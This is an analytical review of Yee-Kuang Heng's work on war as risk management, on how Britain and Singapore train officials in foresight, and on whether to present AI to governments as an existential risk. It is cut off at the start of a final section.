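# Yee-Kuang Heng on AI, Risk and Security in Japan and Asia

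## Heng's career and his theory of war as risk management

Yee-Kuang Heng is professor of international security at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy. His best-known argument is that the wars the United States and Britain fought after the Cold War make most sense as risk management, that is, as attempts to lower the chance of future harm with little expectation of permanently defeating an enemy. He worked out his ideas about risk in a doctoral thesis on Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He has since written about how governments prepare their officials for uncertain dangers, including artificial intelligence, and about Japan's defence ties with European powers.

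Heng took a first degree in international relations and history at the London School of Economics in 1999, then wrote his doctorate there under Christopher Coker, a scholar of war and society. According to the University of Tokyo, he taught at Trinity College Dublin (2004 to 2007), the University of St Andrews (2007 to 2011) and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore (2011 to 2016) before taking his chair in Tokyo. In 2022 he was a visitor at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a term for the risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. There he began a series of interviews for his later study of government foresight.

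### Threats and risks

The theory rests on a distinction between threats and risks, terms that officials tend to use interchangeably. A threat is a danger from an identifiable actor with the capability and intent to do harm. A risk is a possible future harm whose likelihood and form are uncertain, and which people manage rather than defeat. The Soviet Union was a threat, and analysts could count its missiles and argue about what its leaders wanted. The chance that a collapsing state will one day shelter terrorists is a risk, and analysts have little to count when they assess it.

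Heng (2003), in *War as Risk Management*, distinguishes threats from risks. Strategists assess a threat by capability and intent, and a risk by probability and consequences. Governments react to a threat, as NATO did when it set out to deter a Soviet attack, but they try to act on a risk before it takes shape. He thinks the older, threat-based approach had begun to fail. A group of hijackers with box cutters, for example, would barely register on any measure of military capability.

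Economists often use "risk" more strictly than Heng does. Frank Knight, writing in the 1920s, kept the word for cases where the odds are known and called everything else uncertainty. Heng doesn't use Knight's distinction, because nobody can put a figure on the chance of a terrorist attack or a civil war spreading. He uses "risk" in the everyday sense of something that could do serious harm. This is convenient, but if nobody can estimate the probability, it is hard to show that a government misjudged the risk.

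Heng takes the idea of a risk society from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Such a society organises itself around anticipating and managing dangers that it largely produces itself. Its people are better off and more anxious than those in industrial societies, and they argue over who must bear the "bads" rather than who should get the goods. Safety replaces equality as the guiding ideal. Heng departs from Beck by focusing on dangers that other people impose, whereas Beck has in mind the side effects of science and industry, such as nuclear accidents. Beck also says little about how to manage risks, so Heng draws on criminology and risk-management textbooks.

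### Three puzzles, two hypotheses, four concepts

Heng submitted the thesis in August 2003, four months after American troops entered Baghdad, and Routledge published the book version in 2006. Three things had puzzled him. By 2003 the American defence budget exceeded those of the next eight powers combined, yet Washington kept going to war without a doctrine as settled as containment or deterrence had been. The wars had no decisive battles or surrender ceremonies, and Wesley Clark, the general who ran NATO's Kosovo campaign, said the campaign was not really a war. Realism, the school of international relations that explains war by states' pursuit of power and security, also seemed unable to account for these wars. Henry Kissinger opposed war over Kosovo, and John Mearsheimer admitted that realism could explain little about terrorists who work across borders. Heng asked what could explain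 these wars instead.

His main hypothesis is that the wars showed features of risk management in what triggered them, how governments fought and justified them, and how they judged success. His second is that this description fits better than the conventional picture of war, with its noble causes and clear endings. To test both, he asks the same questions about each war, using public speeches, briefings and policy documents from the Clinton and Bush administrations, with Tony Blair's government as a constant. He limits the claim to places where force is feasible and its consequences acceptable, so it covers Iraq but not North Korea.

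Heng's theory relies mainly on four concepts. The first, active anticipation, means acting in response to an event that has not happened. Leaders imagine the future with and without action and conclude that holding back is more dangerous. Heng found versions of this argument in the official case for all three wars.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage is possible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to war, the principle lets a government strike on incomplete evidence if the harm it fears is grave enough, and it moves the burden of proof onto whoever seems to be creating the risk. The judgment can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a danger mistaken for something harmless, as asbestos was until the evidence came in.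 A false positive is a precaution that turns out to have been unnecessary, and Heng's examples are the Y2K computer bug and the war on Iraq.

The idea of reshaping the environment comes from criminology. Criminologists had noticed that police forces and governments were losing faith in reforming offenders and turning to reducing the opportunities for crime. Applied to war, this means leaving a hostile leader in place while limiting his ability to act, or rebuilding a broken state only enough to stop its problems from spreading abroad. Heng calls the second approach "nation-tending", as opposed to nation-building.

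In Heng's theory, success is a "non-event" because it means that the harm does not happen. There is no obvious moment to stop, since a risk can shrink without disappearing and the measures against it may create new risks, which Beck called the boomerang effect. War on this model therefore resembles policing more than a war that ends in decisive victory, as the Second World War did in 1945.

### Kosovo and Afghanistan

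NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999 over Serbian violence against Kosovo's Albanian majority. Heng thinks humanitarian concern only partly explains the campaign. Leaders also feared that the fighting would destabilise Macedonia and Albania and perhaps set NATO members Greece and Turkey against each other. Serbia was no military threat to the alliance, whose defence budget was 25 times larger. NATO ended the campaign with Slobodan Milosevic still in power and Kosovo's legal status unsettled, as one would expect if the aim was to limit a danger. Heng had wrongly predicted that nation-tending would follow. He found a more earnest attempt at nation-building, which he attributed to the number of countries involved.

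Afghanistan served as a control because America was answering an attack on its own soil, with broad international support, and the war could have been ordinary retaliation. Heng still found much the same pattern. President Bush had wanted Osama bin Laden "dead or alive", but by April 2002 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was telling reporters that the goal had never been to go after particular individuals. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said that victory would be measured by what did not happen. Washington was spending 10 billion dollars a year on its 9,000 troops there, and had spent less than 1 billion on reconstruction since 2001. The precautionary principle mattered less than elsewhere, because the harm had already occurred once. The campaign also scattered al-Qaeda's survivors to Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan's tribal areas, where they were harder to watch, so the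 boomerang effect was more important.

### Iraq in 2003

Heng treats the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 as part of a much longer conflict. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq obstructed the inspectors until their work collapsed in 1998, and that December American and British aircraft bombed suspected weapons sites for 70 hours in Operation Desert Fox. Patrols over the no-fly zones in the north and south then turned into a low-grade war, though few people called it one, with more than 5,000 combat sorties in the northern zone alone by August 1999. Its purpose was to keep Saddam Hussein weak and contained, and Heng counts all the sanctions, inspections, patrols and air strikes as risk management.

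Little had changed in Iraq itself to trigger the invasion. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told Congress that what had changed since September 11 was "our appreciation of vulnerability". Rumsfeld also presented the danger in the old terms of capabilities and intentions, but Heng finds little threat when he applies them. Iraq's army was weak after a decade of sanctions, a nuclear weapon was probably several years off, and senior American officers saw no immediate danger in the summer of 2002. Saddam had shown little appetite for terrorism against the United States since a botched attempt to kill the elder George Bush in 1993, and captured al-Qaeda planners reportedly said that bin Laden had turned down an alliance with him.

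Probability and consequences are closer to what worried leaders. They feared that Saddam might rebuild his arsenal and give a weapon to terrorists, and that the result could be worse than September 11. Two days before the invasion, Blair told Parliament that the link between states like Iraq and terrorists was loose, but that the possibility of the two coming together was a real and present danger. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had written in September 2002 that it had no direct information but that Iraq "probably" held chemical stockpiles. Heng remarks that the West was increasingly going to war over probables and possibilities.

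Even this may make the reasoning sound better than it was. According to an account Heng quotes, the Bush team focused on consequences rather than probabilities. But risk depends on both, and if probability is ignored, any hostile government that could conceivably do something terrible becomes a candidate for invasion.

The justification closely followed the pattern of active anticipation. Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney both said that the risks of inaction were far greater than the risks of action, and Bush repeated this on the eve of war. Clinton and Blair had defended Desert Fox in nearly the same words in 1998. This continuity is one of Heng's more useful findings, since critics at the time treated Bush's doctrine as a sharp break. Heng also lists the obvious risks of action, including heavy casualties, terrorist reprisals, a fractured Iraq and damage to international institutions.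 These must be weighed too before the argument about inaction can settle whether to go to war.

The administration took a precautionary approach to proof. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that she did not want the "smoking gun" to be a mushroom cloud, meaning that a government that waits for certainty may get it only when the disaster happens. The administration called its policy pre-emption, but Heng uses the Pentagon's own dictionary to argue that the Iraq war was preventive. The dictionary says pre-emption requires incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive war starts from the belief that conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay is dangerous. The distinction matters in law because a state has some right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but not when it only fears one in the distant future.

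The Iraq case gave Heng trouble when he came to judge success. Risk managers normally reduce and contain risks rather than eliminate them, so overthrowing Saddam was the kind of drastic, visible solution we would not expect under his theory. Heng says early on that it could nullify his claim. He treats the regime change as an unnecessarily drastic exception that happened because officials prematurely treated a risk as an urgent threat. He also finds the non-event in the years before the invasion. He argues that the missing weapons and the quick collapse of Iraq's forces vindicated the long effort that had kept the country weak.

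This reading is neat and probably right about containment, but it means that the policy that succeeded was the one the invasion replaced. The 2003 war fits the theory well in its origins and justification but departs from it at the end.

### How far the argument holds

No one can tell from a non-event alone what caused it. In November 2001 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, declared victory in the opening battle against terrorism because two periods of very high alert had passed without another attack. But there would also have been no attack if al-Qaeda had planned none for those weeks. Heng notes that counting terrorist incidents is unreliable for a similar reason, since a lull may reflect better precautions, disruption, or long preparation for something bigger. He does not apply this point to non-events, though it holds equally for them.

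Heng says he is describing the standard that leaders used, without claiming that the wars were right. This defence is fair as long as he only describes, but it fails when he writes that a non-event "vindicated" the containment of Iraq, because there he applies the standard himself. Iraq is the case where he can best justify doing so, since investigators can look for weapons, fail to find them and ask why they are missing, whereas an attack that nobody launched leaves much less to examine.

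Kosovo is harder to judge. By Heng's figures, about 2,500 people had died there before NATO intervened, and an estimated 3,000 died during the bombing, most of them Albanians killed by Serbs. The harm NATO avoided was a wider regional war, but crediting the bombing with that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Fighting between Albanian separatists and the government did break out in Macedonia in 2001.

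A second doubt is that politicians may talk about risk to sell a war they want for other reasons. Heng grants that official statements cannot be taken at face value and that the language of risk can hide other motives. He replies that different officials, in two very different administrations, reasoned in the same way about three different wars. This consistency makes the pattern hard to dismiss as one speechwriter's habit, but it does not show that the reasoning caused the wars, since politicians will also reuse a sales pitch that works. The records that might settle the matter were still secret in 2003, and Heng expressly leaves aside whether governments chose risk management deliberately or stumbled into it. The first hypothesis therefore holds up as a claim about a pattern but remains unproven as an explanation of what started the wars.

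The thesis also draws on what leaders did, which is better evidence than what they said. Leaders who had compared Milosevic to Hitler left him in office, which was awkward for them and which a theory based on rhetoric alone would not predict. But even this kind of evidence can have other explanations. Heng himself thinks Washington played down bin Laden partly to cover its failure to catch him.

Heng's most interesting reply to sceptics concerns Iraq, the case that fits his theory worst. He suggests that officials inflated a risk into an imminent threat, perhaps because the public accepts a war of necessity more readily than a war of choice. If so, the risk was their real concern and the threat was the cover story, which is the reverse of what a sceptic would suppose. This is still an inference from public statements.

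The second hypothesis faces an easier test than it should. Heng compares his account with a picture of war drawn largely from 1945, and almost any theory would do better than that picture. Even he concedes that the Korean War never formally ended and that American officials in Vietnam defined victory as showing the enemy that it could not win. He reports two stronger rival views but doesn't compare the theories in detail. The historian Andrew Bacevich argued that the Kosovo campaign was about preserving American primacy in Europe, and the strategist Colin Gray held that after September 11 all the players had followed a realist script. Prominent realists opposed some of these wars, but that is weak evidence against realism, because a theory can explain a war that its supporters advised against.

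### The theory after 2006

Security scholars drew heavily on Beck in the mid-2000s but did little more with the idea afterwards. Heng returned to it in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2018, arguing that risk management still shaped the campaigns in Libya and Syria and against Islamic State, as well as counter-terrorism operations from Niger to Yemen and Somalia. He examined the newer wars under four headings: the strategic context, the language of risk, air power, and the managerial ethos of the operations.

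Strategic context is the awkward heading for the theory, because by 2018 governments were worrying less about terrorism and more about rivalry between great powers. The thesis's whole argument depended on the end of the Cold War, since Western governments could use force to manage risks only once they had stopped fearing escalation with a nuclear rival. The more that fear returns, the fewer places the theory can apply. The second heading covers the terms in which politicians weigh military action, so the doubt about sincerity applies equally to the newer wars. Reliance on air power and a managerial style are patterns of conduct, and in that respect they are firmer evidence. Both were already visible in Kosovo, where NATO fought from the air and settled for containing the problem.

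Coker and the Danish scholar Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen developed related versions of the theory. In his early work, Rasmussen asks how an institution such as NATO comes to define something as a danger, and he stresses, as Beck does, that such dangers often follow from one's own actions. Heng mostly takes the definition as given, looks at what governments do next, and concentrates on risks that come from others. Coker writes about what war means to Western societies that have lost their grand causes and want to fight with as little suffering as possible. In a 2009 book, he argued that they now go to war to manage risks rather than for ideology or religion. Heng's version is the most procedural of the three. It amounts to a list of questions, many borrowed from criminology, that one can ask about any campaign.

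## How Britain and Singapore train officials to think about uncertain futures

When Heng moved to Singapore in 2011, pandemics and banking crises, against which air power is little use, were among the dangers that most worried its leaders. He kept using Beck's idea of a risk society but turned from studying war to studying how governments try to anticipate dangers.

### Singapore as a global city

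In a 2013 article in *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, Heng used speeches and official statements to trace how Singapore's leaders have described their country's vulnerability. After independence, they worried about its tiny size, lack of resources, fragile ethnic harmony and larger, possibly hostile neighbours. They responded by making Singapore a global city, a hub for worldwide flows of goods and money, which gave the major powers a stake in its survival. But the airport, port and financial centre that support this role can also let in diseases, financial contagion, terrorist funds and the trade in weapons of mass destruction. Heng found that leaders increasingly described these connections as a weakness.

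Heng (2016) turned this into a general argument in *Managing Global Risks in the Urban Age*. He thinks the cities that do most to make globalisation possible are also the most vulnerable to the dangers it spreads. The respiratory disease SARS reached Toronto by air in 2003, and Dubai and Tokyo screened passengers and planes during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Singapore is his main case because it depends on its connections more than any other global city, and because the September 11 attacks, SARS and financial turbulence all hurt it within a decade. Heng wants security scholars, who mostly study states, to study cities as well. He combines Beck's work on risk with Saskia Sassen's and Manuel Castells's work on global cities, which was not mainly about security.

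The paradox is real, though "most vulnerable" overstates it. A new disease is likely to reach a well-connected city early, but such a city also tends to have money, good hospitals and competent officials, and a poorer place that the disease reaches later may suffer more. The argument does show that the connections Singapore built to make up for its small size exposed it to a new risk, a result much like the boomerang effect in Heng's theory of war. Singapore can't cut those connections without losing its livelihood, so it has a strong reason to look for early warnings.

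### Horizon scanning and the Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore's defence ministry took up scenario planning in the 1980s. Planners write several plausible stories about the future and use them to test current plans. Heng (2023), in *Futures Ecosystems and Nudges for Futures Literacy*, notes that this method tends to extend existing trends and works poorly for sharp breaks. Singapore faced two such breaks in quick succession. After September 11 the authorities discovered an Islamist terror cell they had missed, and in 2003 SARS arrived.

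The government responded with the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which it placed in the National Security Coordination Secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to policy. The programme worked with DSO National Laboratories, a defence research agency, on software for spotting emerging trends. It aimed to warn of surprises two to five years ahead and to get policymakers used to making decisions in terms of risk.

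In 2009 the Prime Minister's Office added the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), with a looser brief to look into blind spots, pursue open-ended long-term research and try out new methods. The ministries of defence, trade and education and the Singapore Food Agency, among others, set up their own units. By 2013 about 150 public officers were doing this kind of work, on subjects from climate change to artificial intelligence.

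### Nudging the nudgers

Heng published his study of this training as a working paper in March 2023 and as a journal article in 2024. Heng (2024), in *Building futures literacy*, asks how governments prepare civil servants to think systematically about uncertain and threatening futures. Futures literacy is the ability to imagine several possible futures and use them to question one's assumptions about the present. Someone with this skill need not predict whether a pandemic will come in 2030, but should notice when a hospital plan relies on an unstated assumption that none will.

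Officials have many reasons not to think about uncertain futures. Elections reward short-term thinking, departments protect their own interests, and urgent business crowds out slow-moving problems. Heng proposed learning from an earlier campaign to change how civil servants work, which drew on nudge theory. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this theory, arguing that governments can steer people by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding any option or much altering the financial incentives. A café, for example, can nudge customers toward fruit by putting it at eye level. Britain set up a Behavioural Insights Team, soon nicknamed the Nudge Unit, to apply such ideas to matters like paying taxes on time. Officials had spent years nudging the public, and Heng asked how to "nudge the nudgers" to consider uncertain futures.

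In the 2024 article, part of a collection on threat perception, Heng uses "threat" for vague dangers that may have no enemy behind them. In his thesis he would have called most of these risks. He borrows four signs of threat perception from the political scientist Raymond Cohen and studies two of them, the search for alternative responses and the buildup of resources to cope. He leaves aside how leaders talk about a danger and how observers describe the leaders' state of mind, which is a sensible choice after a thesis that relied so heavily on speeches.

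Heng interviewed 18 people, a mix of civil servants in government futures units and consultants who work with them. The interviews were semi-structured: he had topics to cover but let the conversation move beyond them. He kept the speakers anonymous so that they would talk freely. He found his first contacts through academic and government networks and others by referral. He then compared their accounts with speeches, policy statements, press releases and training documents.

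Heng chose Britain and Singapore because both have put money and staff into foresight and took it up after a series of shocks. Britain's shocks were the fuel protests of 2000, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock and the deaths of British citizens on September 11. They led to a national risk assessment and, in 2008, to the first public National Risk Register. The two governments also exchange people and ideas far more than, for example, Japan and New Zealand do.

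In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GOS) handles much of the work. It trains officials, advises departments that want their own futures teams and runs networks between them. The Ministry of Defence has a separate think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which publishes a long-range survey called *Global Strategic Trends*. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has also advertised for someone to lead work on futures and emerging technology.

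### Toolkits, networks and red boxes

Thaler and Sunstein advise governments to make the desired behaviour easy and fun. David Halpern, who ran the Nudge Unit, recommends making it easy, attractive, social and timely. Heng groups his findings under two headings, "make it easy and social" and "make it fun".

GOS makes foresight easier with a short introductory guide and a Futures Toolkit, which outside consultants wrote. The toolkit explains methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. It also suggests "pathways" for combining methods to suit different agencies. A consultant told Heng that full scenarios can get in the way because they are too complicated. CSF has a toolkit, a glossary and a cheat sheet for starting a futures unit. It also has workshops at the Civil Service College that teach techniques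 such as backcasting, which means imagining a future and working back through the steps that would lead to it. One Singapore official recommended a "drip-feed" of half-finished papers, since readers feel less pressure when a draft is plainly rough.

The social side consists mostly of meetings. Britain's permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in their departments, meet to discuss long-term topics, and a GOS workshop on setting up horizon-scanning teams drew more than 100 practitioners. In Singapore, deputy secretaries meet every quarter, and more junior staff have a regular session called Sandbox. The theory is that people who are unsure what to do look at what their colleagues are doing. CSF began with what one official called a "crazyesque roadshow" around the ministries. The same official thought "nagging" described the centre's work better than nudging.

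Senior patrons also matter to foresight work. Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, played a key role in founding CSF, and Patrick Vallance wrote the foreword to the GOS guide when he was Britain's chief scientific adviser. Heng links their influence to the messenger effect, people's tendency to take advice more seriously when it comes from someone they respect. But a British consultant told him that official interest in foresight had risen and fallen for decades as governments and chief advisers changed, and that an organisation's memory can "thin out" between periods of interest.

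Heng's most specific suggestion is to use the red boxes in which British ministers receive their daily papers. A minister's private secretary could add one or two papers about the future, or flag an item that looks harmless but could set off a chain of failures. The idea grew out of conversations with a British parliamentarian, and Heng did not see anyone put it into practice. It comes closest in the study to a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, because it changes what the minister sees but leaves the minister free to ignore it.

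### Cards, games and Biscuit Books

The British toolkit's creators wanted training to be "fun and intuitive", so it uses simple formats such as treasure maps and horse races. GOS also published a Trend Deck, a set of cards covering 118 long-term trends in areas like technology and population. CSF has a similar deck about the forces that may shape the next 20 years, including one card on technology and AI taking over human work. The games have no winners, and the cards give people from different departments topics to debate.

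Both governments also use fiction. A Royal Air Force team collected short stories by its own personnel about what the service might look like in 2040, and asked readers to imagine themselves in the stories and discuss them with colleagues. CSF's 2021 magazine described "Faithflix", a pun on Netflix, in writing about spiritual life online, and the centre employs former freelance writers and poets. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory produces the Biscuit Books, short guides to difficult subjects that are meant to be read over a cup of tea. The one on foresight, *Unfogging the Future*, opens with a chapter called "So, what is this futures thing?"

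The reasoning behind using games is fair. Many officials find the subject daunting or slightly embarrassing, and some line managers dislike the word "futures" so much that staff may have to relabel their projects as strategic planning. A game gets people to attend, but getting them to do anything afterwards is harder. An official at Britain's Department for Education warned that a "big-bang" launch is a useful hook only if someone has planned for what comes next.

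### Two meanings of "nudge"

In the working paper, Heng kept Thaler and Sunstein's definition. He called futures units "choice architects", their term for whoever arranges the options others face, and framed the whole study around existential risk. On this account, nudges suit decisions that, like those about existential risk, are rare and difficult and have results that come too late to learn from.

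By 2024 he had replaced the narrow definition of a nudge with the dictionary one, gentle encouragement. He had also made uncertainty and threat perception the focus of the study and moved existential risk to its edges. The new definition fits the evidence better. A café manager who wants people to eat fruit knows which choice is right, but a futures unit usually doesn't know what the department should decide and only wants it to consider more possibilities. Toolkits and workshops are training, and few of them change how options are presented.

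The drawback of this change is that gentle encouragement covers almost anything a training unit might do short of giving orders. Heng accepts that the bar is low. He also says that GOS has never endorsed or referred to Thaler and Sunstein's work, so the link to nudge theory is his own interpretation. "Easy", "social" and "fun" are useful labels for what the units do, but they don't explain why some departments took up foresight and others did not.

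Heng's more original finding is that officials in both countries used the same terms, such as "sense-making", and the same techniques, such as Delphi. He calls this a "linguistic architecture" and thinks it may matter more here than choice architecture. Problems like climate change cross departmental boundaries, and people who share a vocabulary can discuss them without first arguing over terms. One Singapore official hoped that a "shared house view" would eventually emerge.

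The shared vocabulary is probably real, but agreement between the two countries is weak evidence of how far it has spread. Heng records that CSF studied the British model before designing its own products, and that one non-profit, the School of International Futures, has trained both GOS staff and defence officials. Heng also notes that former officials teach many of the courses and that consultants have moved in and out of government. We should expect people who learned from the same teachers and handbooks to sound alike, and we can learn little from them about officials who never took a course. A shared vocabulary can also narrow discussion if everyone learns to look for the same kinds of surprise.

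### Whether the training changes decisions

Most of the people Heng interviewed practise or teach foresight, and he notes that they were keen to make the work better known. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of what the units do than of whether the work helps. Finding interviewees by referral makes this problem worse, because enthusiasts tend to recommend other enthusiasts. A GOS official told Heng about sceptical line managers, and interviews with the managers themselves would have been useful. The choice of countries has a similar weakness, because both governments had embraced foresight and there is no reluctant or indifferent one to compare them with.

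The study also does not measure outcomes. One consultant told Heng that futurists "tend not to be very good at linking futures work with outcomes". Others offered less demanding tests, such as a more structured conversation or better questions. These are reasonable goals, but a department can meet them without changing its decisions.

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre makes the boldest claim of influence. Its head of futures, Commodore Peter Olive, said in 2023 that the 2018 edition of *Global Strategic Trends* had informed the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 review of foreign and defence policy. He linked the review to the first rise in defence and security spending in a generation. Olive was describing his own unit's work, and a report can inform a review without changing its decisions.

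There is clearer evidence of a missed opportunity in the national risk assessment behind the National Risk Register. One would most expect a government to use GOS's toolkit there, but it played no part. A GOS official explained that the assessment looked only two to five years ahead, which was too short for the toolkit's methods, yet Singapore built its horizon-scanning programme for exactly that period. The British assessment did include some foresight, since the Ministry of Defence reports that the assessment drew on parts of *Global Strategic Trends*. In 2020 Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, writing for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, still listed weak long-term and futures thinking across the civil service among the failings of British risk management.

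Research on nudging offers only limited help. Heng cites *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed a large collection of nudge experiments. Journals prefer positive results, so published studies make nudges look more effective than they are. The original analysis found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Correcting for the bias reduced the estimate to 0.04, and the data fitted no average effect about as well as a small one. The results were worse for the kinds of nudge that most resemble Heng's. Providing information, which includes telling people what others do, had an average effect of zero, with strong evidence against any effect. The evidence also pointed to no effect for reminders and similar help. It was inconclusive for changes to how options are arranged, such as a new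 default.

The Data Colada blog, however, objected to pooling studies of such different things, and Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the issue was important. They had also found wide variation, so some nudges may work well even if the average nudge does not. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude in a review that the same nudge can succeed in one setting and backfire in another, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

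The most useful figures for governments come from the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the full records of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, these nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The effect was small but reliable, which is the best reason not to dismiss nudging altogether.

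None of these trials tested civil servants learning foresight, and Heng's broader definition makes his subject even less like what they tested. They should still make us cautious about assuming that a method works because it is easy and social. People's existing wishes seem to matter a good deal. *Emotion Beyond Bias* says that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. Halpern likewise thought nudges work best as reminders of something people know they should do. If so, card decks and workshops will mostly reach officials who are already interested, and managers who call foresight a waste of time will stay away.

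Governments could test whether the training changes the advice that ministers receive. A unit with more applicants than places could choose by lottery who takes the course first. A year later, assessors who do not know which officials attended could compare the policy papers of both groups. This would not show whether the training had made the country safer.

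## Whether to present AI to governments as an existential risk

Heng once raised AI and existential risk with some civil servants, and one replied, "oh, something like those Terminator movies?" He tells the story near the start of his 2023 working paper as a warning about how the subject can sound to officials. According to his profile at CSER, the Cambridge centre where he was a visitor, his work on risk assessment and futures literacy deals particularly with climate change and AI, but he has written little about AI itself. His remarks on it are scattered through the working paper and the 2024 article, and several of the most quotable ones there come from people he interviewed.

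The comparison with the films had come up before. In September 2018 CSF, CSER and another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, held a three-day workshop on risk and AI for Singaporean officials, academics and people from industry. According to *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019), one participant complained that the media caricatured the future risks of AI with references to "Terminator" and to Skynet, the hostile computer system in those films. He wanted the right issues to get attention without causing needless panic.

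### The argument and whose it is

In 2023 Heng wrote that advocates need to avoid what a London futures consultancy called policymakers' "allergic reaction" to existential risk. The 2024 article adds two worries. A futures officer in Singapore told Heng that the existential label can make solutions feel out of reach and overwhelm policymakers instead of moving them to act. A British futures official wrote to him that the emphasis on big threats such as AI could draw too much attention to low-probability risks, while governments still overlook plenty of "pretty bad" ones, such as the next pandemic. Heng states both points in his own voice and credits them only in footnotes, so a reader could easily take them for his findings. Each comes from one person, though Heng evidently finds both reasonable.

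Heng thinks that properly framing AI can show officials their options and the different futures these might lead to. A labour ministry, for example, could compare a future in which AI replaces most clerical staff with one in which it mainly assists them, and ask which of today's policies would suit both. He also recommends role-play, so that officials get used to AI issues before making real decisions. A consultancy added that advocates may sometimes need to present such ideas in a boring, routine way, as things that could happen on an official's watch. An official at CSF hoped that ministries would eventually reach a "shared house view" on AI.

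### Boring apocalypses

Heng borrows the phrase "boring apocalypses" from a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues. It refers to the idea that weaknesses in technology and government that develop slowly can matter as much as a sudden catastrophe, because they leave a society less able to survive a shock. Matthijs Maas, one of Liu's co-authors, later helped write CSER's evidence to Parliament, which explains the reasoning. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues point out that a major earthquake only becomes a risk if people have built infrastructure that it can bring down. They divide a global catastrophe into the failure of a critical system, the spread of the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. Fixing one hazard may achieve little if the last two remain as likely as before.

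On this view, AI could contribute to a disaster without anything like a robot uprising. Avin and colleagues worry that political polarisation and new technologies are making it harder for democracies to agree on the facts and act together in a crisis. At the 2018 workshop, some participants feared that if everyone relied on similar digital systems, people would start to think alike and society would adapt less well to change.

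This gives officials more familiar work than preparing for the end of the world. But Heng does not explain how a weakness of this kind, combined with AI, would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, and most weaknesses never will. The idea also doesn't settle whether to call AI an existential risk, because Liu and colleagues were writing about existential risk, and a permanent collapse would be existential even if it came about slowly.

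Heng also notes that nuclear war was an existential danger long before AI or climate change. The Institute for the Future, founded in 1968, was a spin-off of the RAND Corporation, which pioneered theories of nuclear deterrence. He uses this history to show that thinking about catastrophic futures is not new. Though he does not say so, this history also counts against the worry about overwhelming officials, because governments that knew a nuclear war might destroy them still built early-warning systems and negotiated arms-control treaties.

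### From existential risk to threats

The 2023 working paper uses the abbreviation "X-R" throughout, while the 2024 article mentions existential risk mainly to discuss the label's drawbacks. Some passages change little except for the term. Nuclear war, which "was an existential risk" in the working paper, "posed a grave threat to humanity" in the article. A British parliamentarian had told Heng that nothing in the ministerial code explained what an existential risk might be, but in the article the missing guidance is about "passive" threats and uncertainty. The article also omits the Terminator story and the "allergic reaction".

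Heng does not explain the change, though the theme of the collection he was writing for may account for most of it. He ended up following the advice he had received in Singapore. One edit went in the opposite direction, changing the "things" that might happen on an official's watch to "catastrophic things".

### Whether officials recoil from the label

The evidence that officials recoil is weak. The Terminator remark might have been a joke, or a sincere attempt to connect a strange idea with something familiar, and Heng doesn't report what the civil servant said next. The "allergic reaction" is a consultancy's description of its clients. The consultancy deals with officials regularly, so its warning is useful, but we can't infer from it how common the reaction is or whether the word "existential" causes it. Some officials may doubt the danger itself, and a gentler name would not change their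 minds.

Heng's own working paper includes counterexamples. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, called climate change an existential risk. Japan's 2022 security strategy described climate change and infectious disease as global challenges that put the very existence of humankind at risk. In Britain, a House of Lords committee produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in 2021. A parliamentarian described the work to Heng as an "extraordinary process" in which every member understood that the stakes went beyond normal political life. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment, notes that the question of whether AI poses existential risks had also come up in the White House and Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

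Senior politicians can therefore accept this language, at least in speeches and strategies. It may be more of a problem for the lower-ranking officials who have to turn an alarming phrase into a budget line. Some of the workshop's participants recognised this difficulty. Kong and colleagues record the term "deep regret" for people who are too anxious to think beyond conventional ideas of the future, which is close to what the Singaporean officer described to Heng more than five years later. The effect is plausible, but neither the workshop nor Heng's interviews tested it. A fair test would give two groups of officials the same briefing on AI, with the word "existential" in only one version, and compare the measures they propose.

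The Lords committee's term "extreme risk" may be a workable compromise. Avin and colleagues used it to cover both existential risks and global catastrophic risks, which on one common definition would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The term conveys severity without requiring an official to decide whether a disaster would be permanent.

### Whether AI crowds out other dangers

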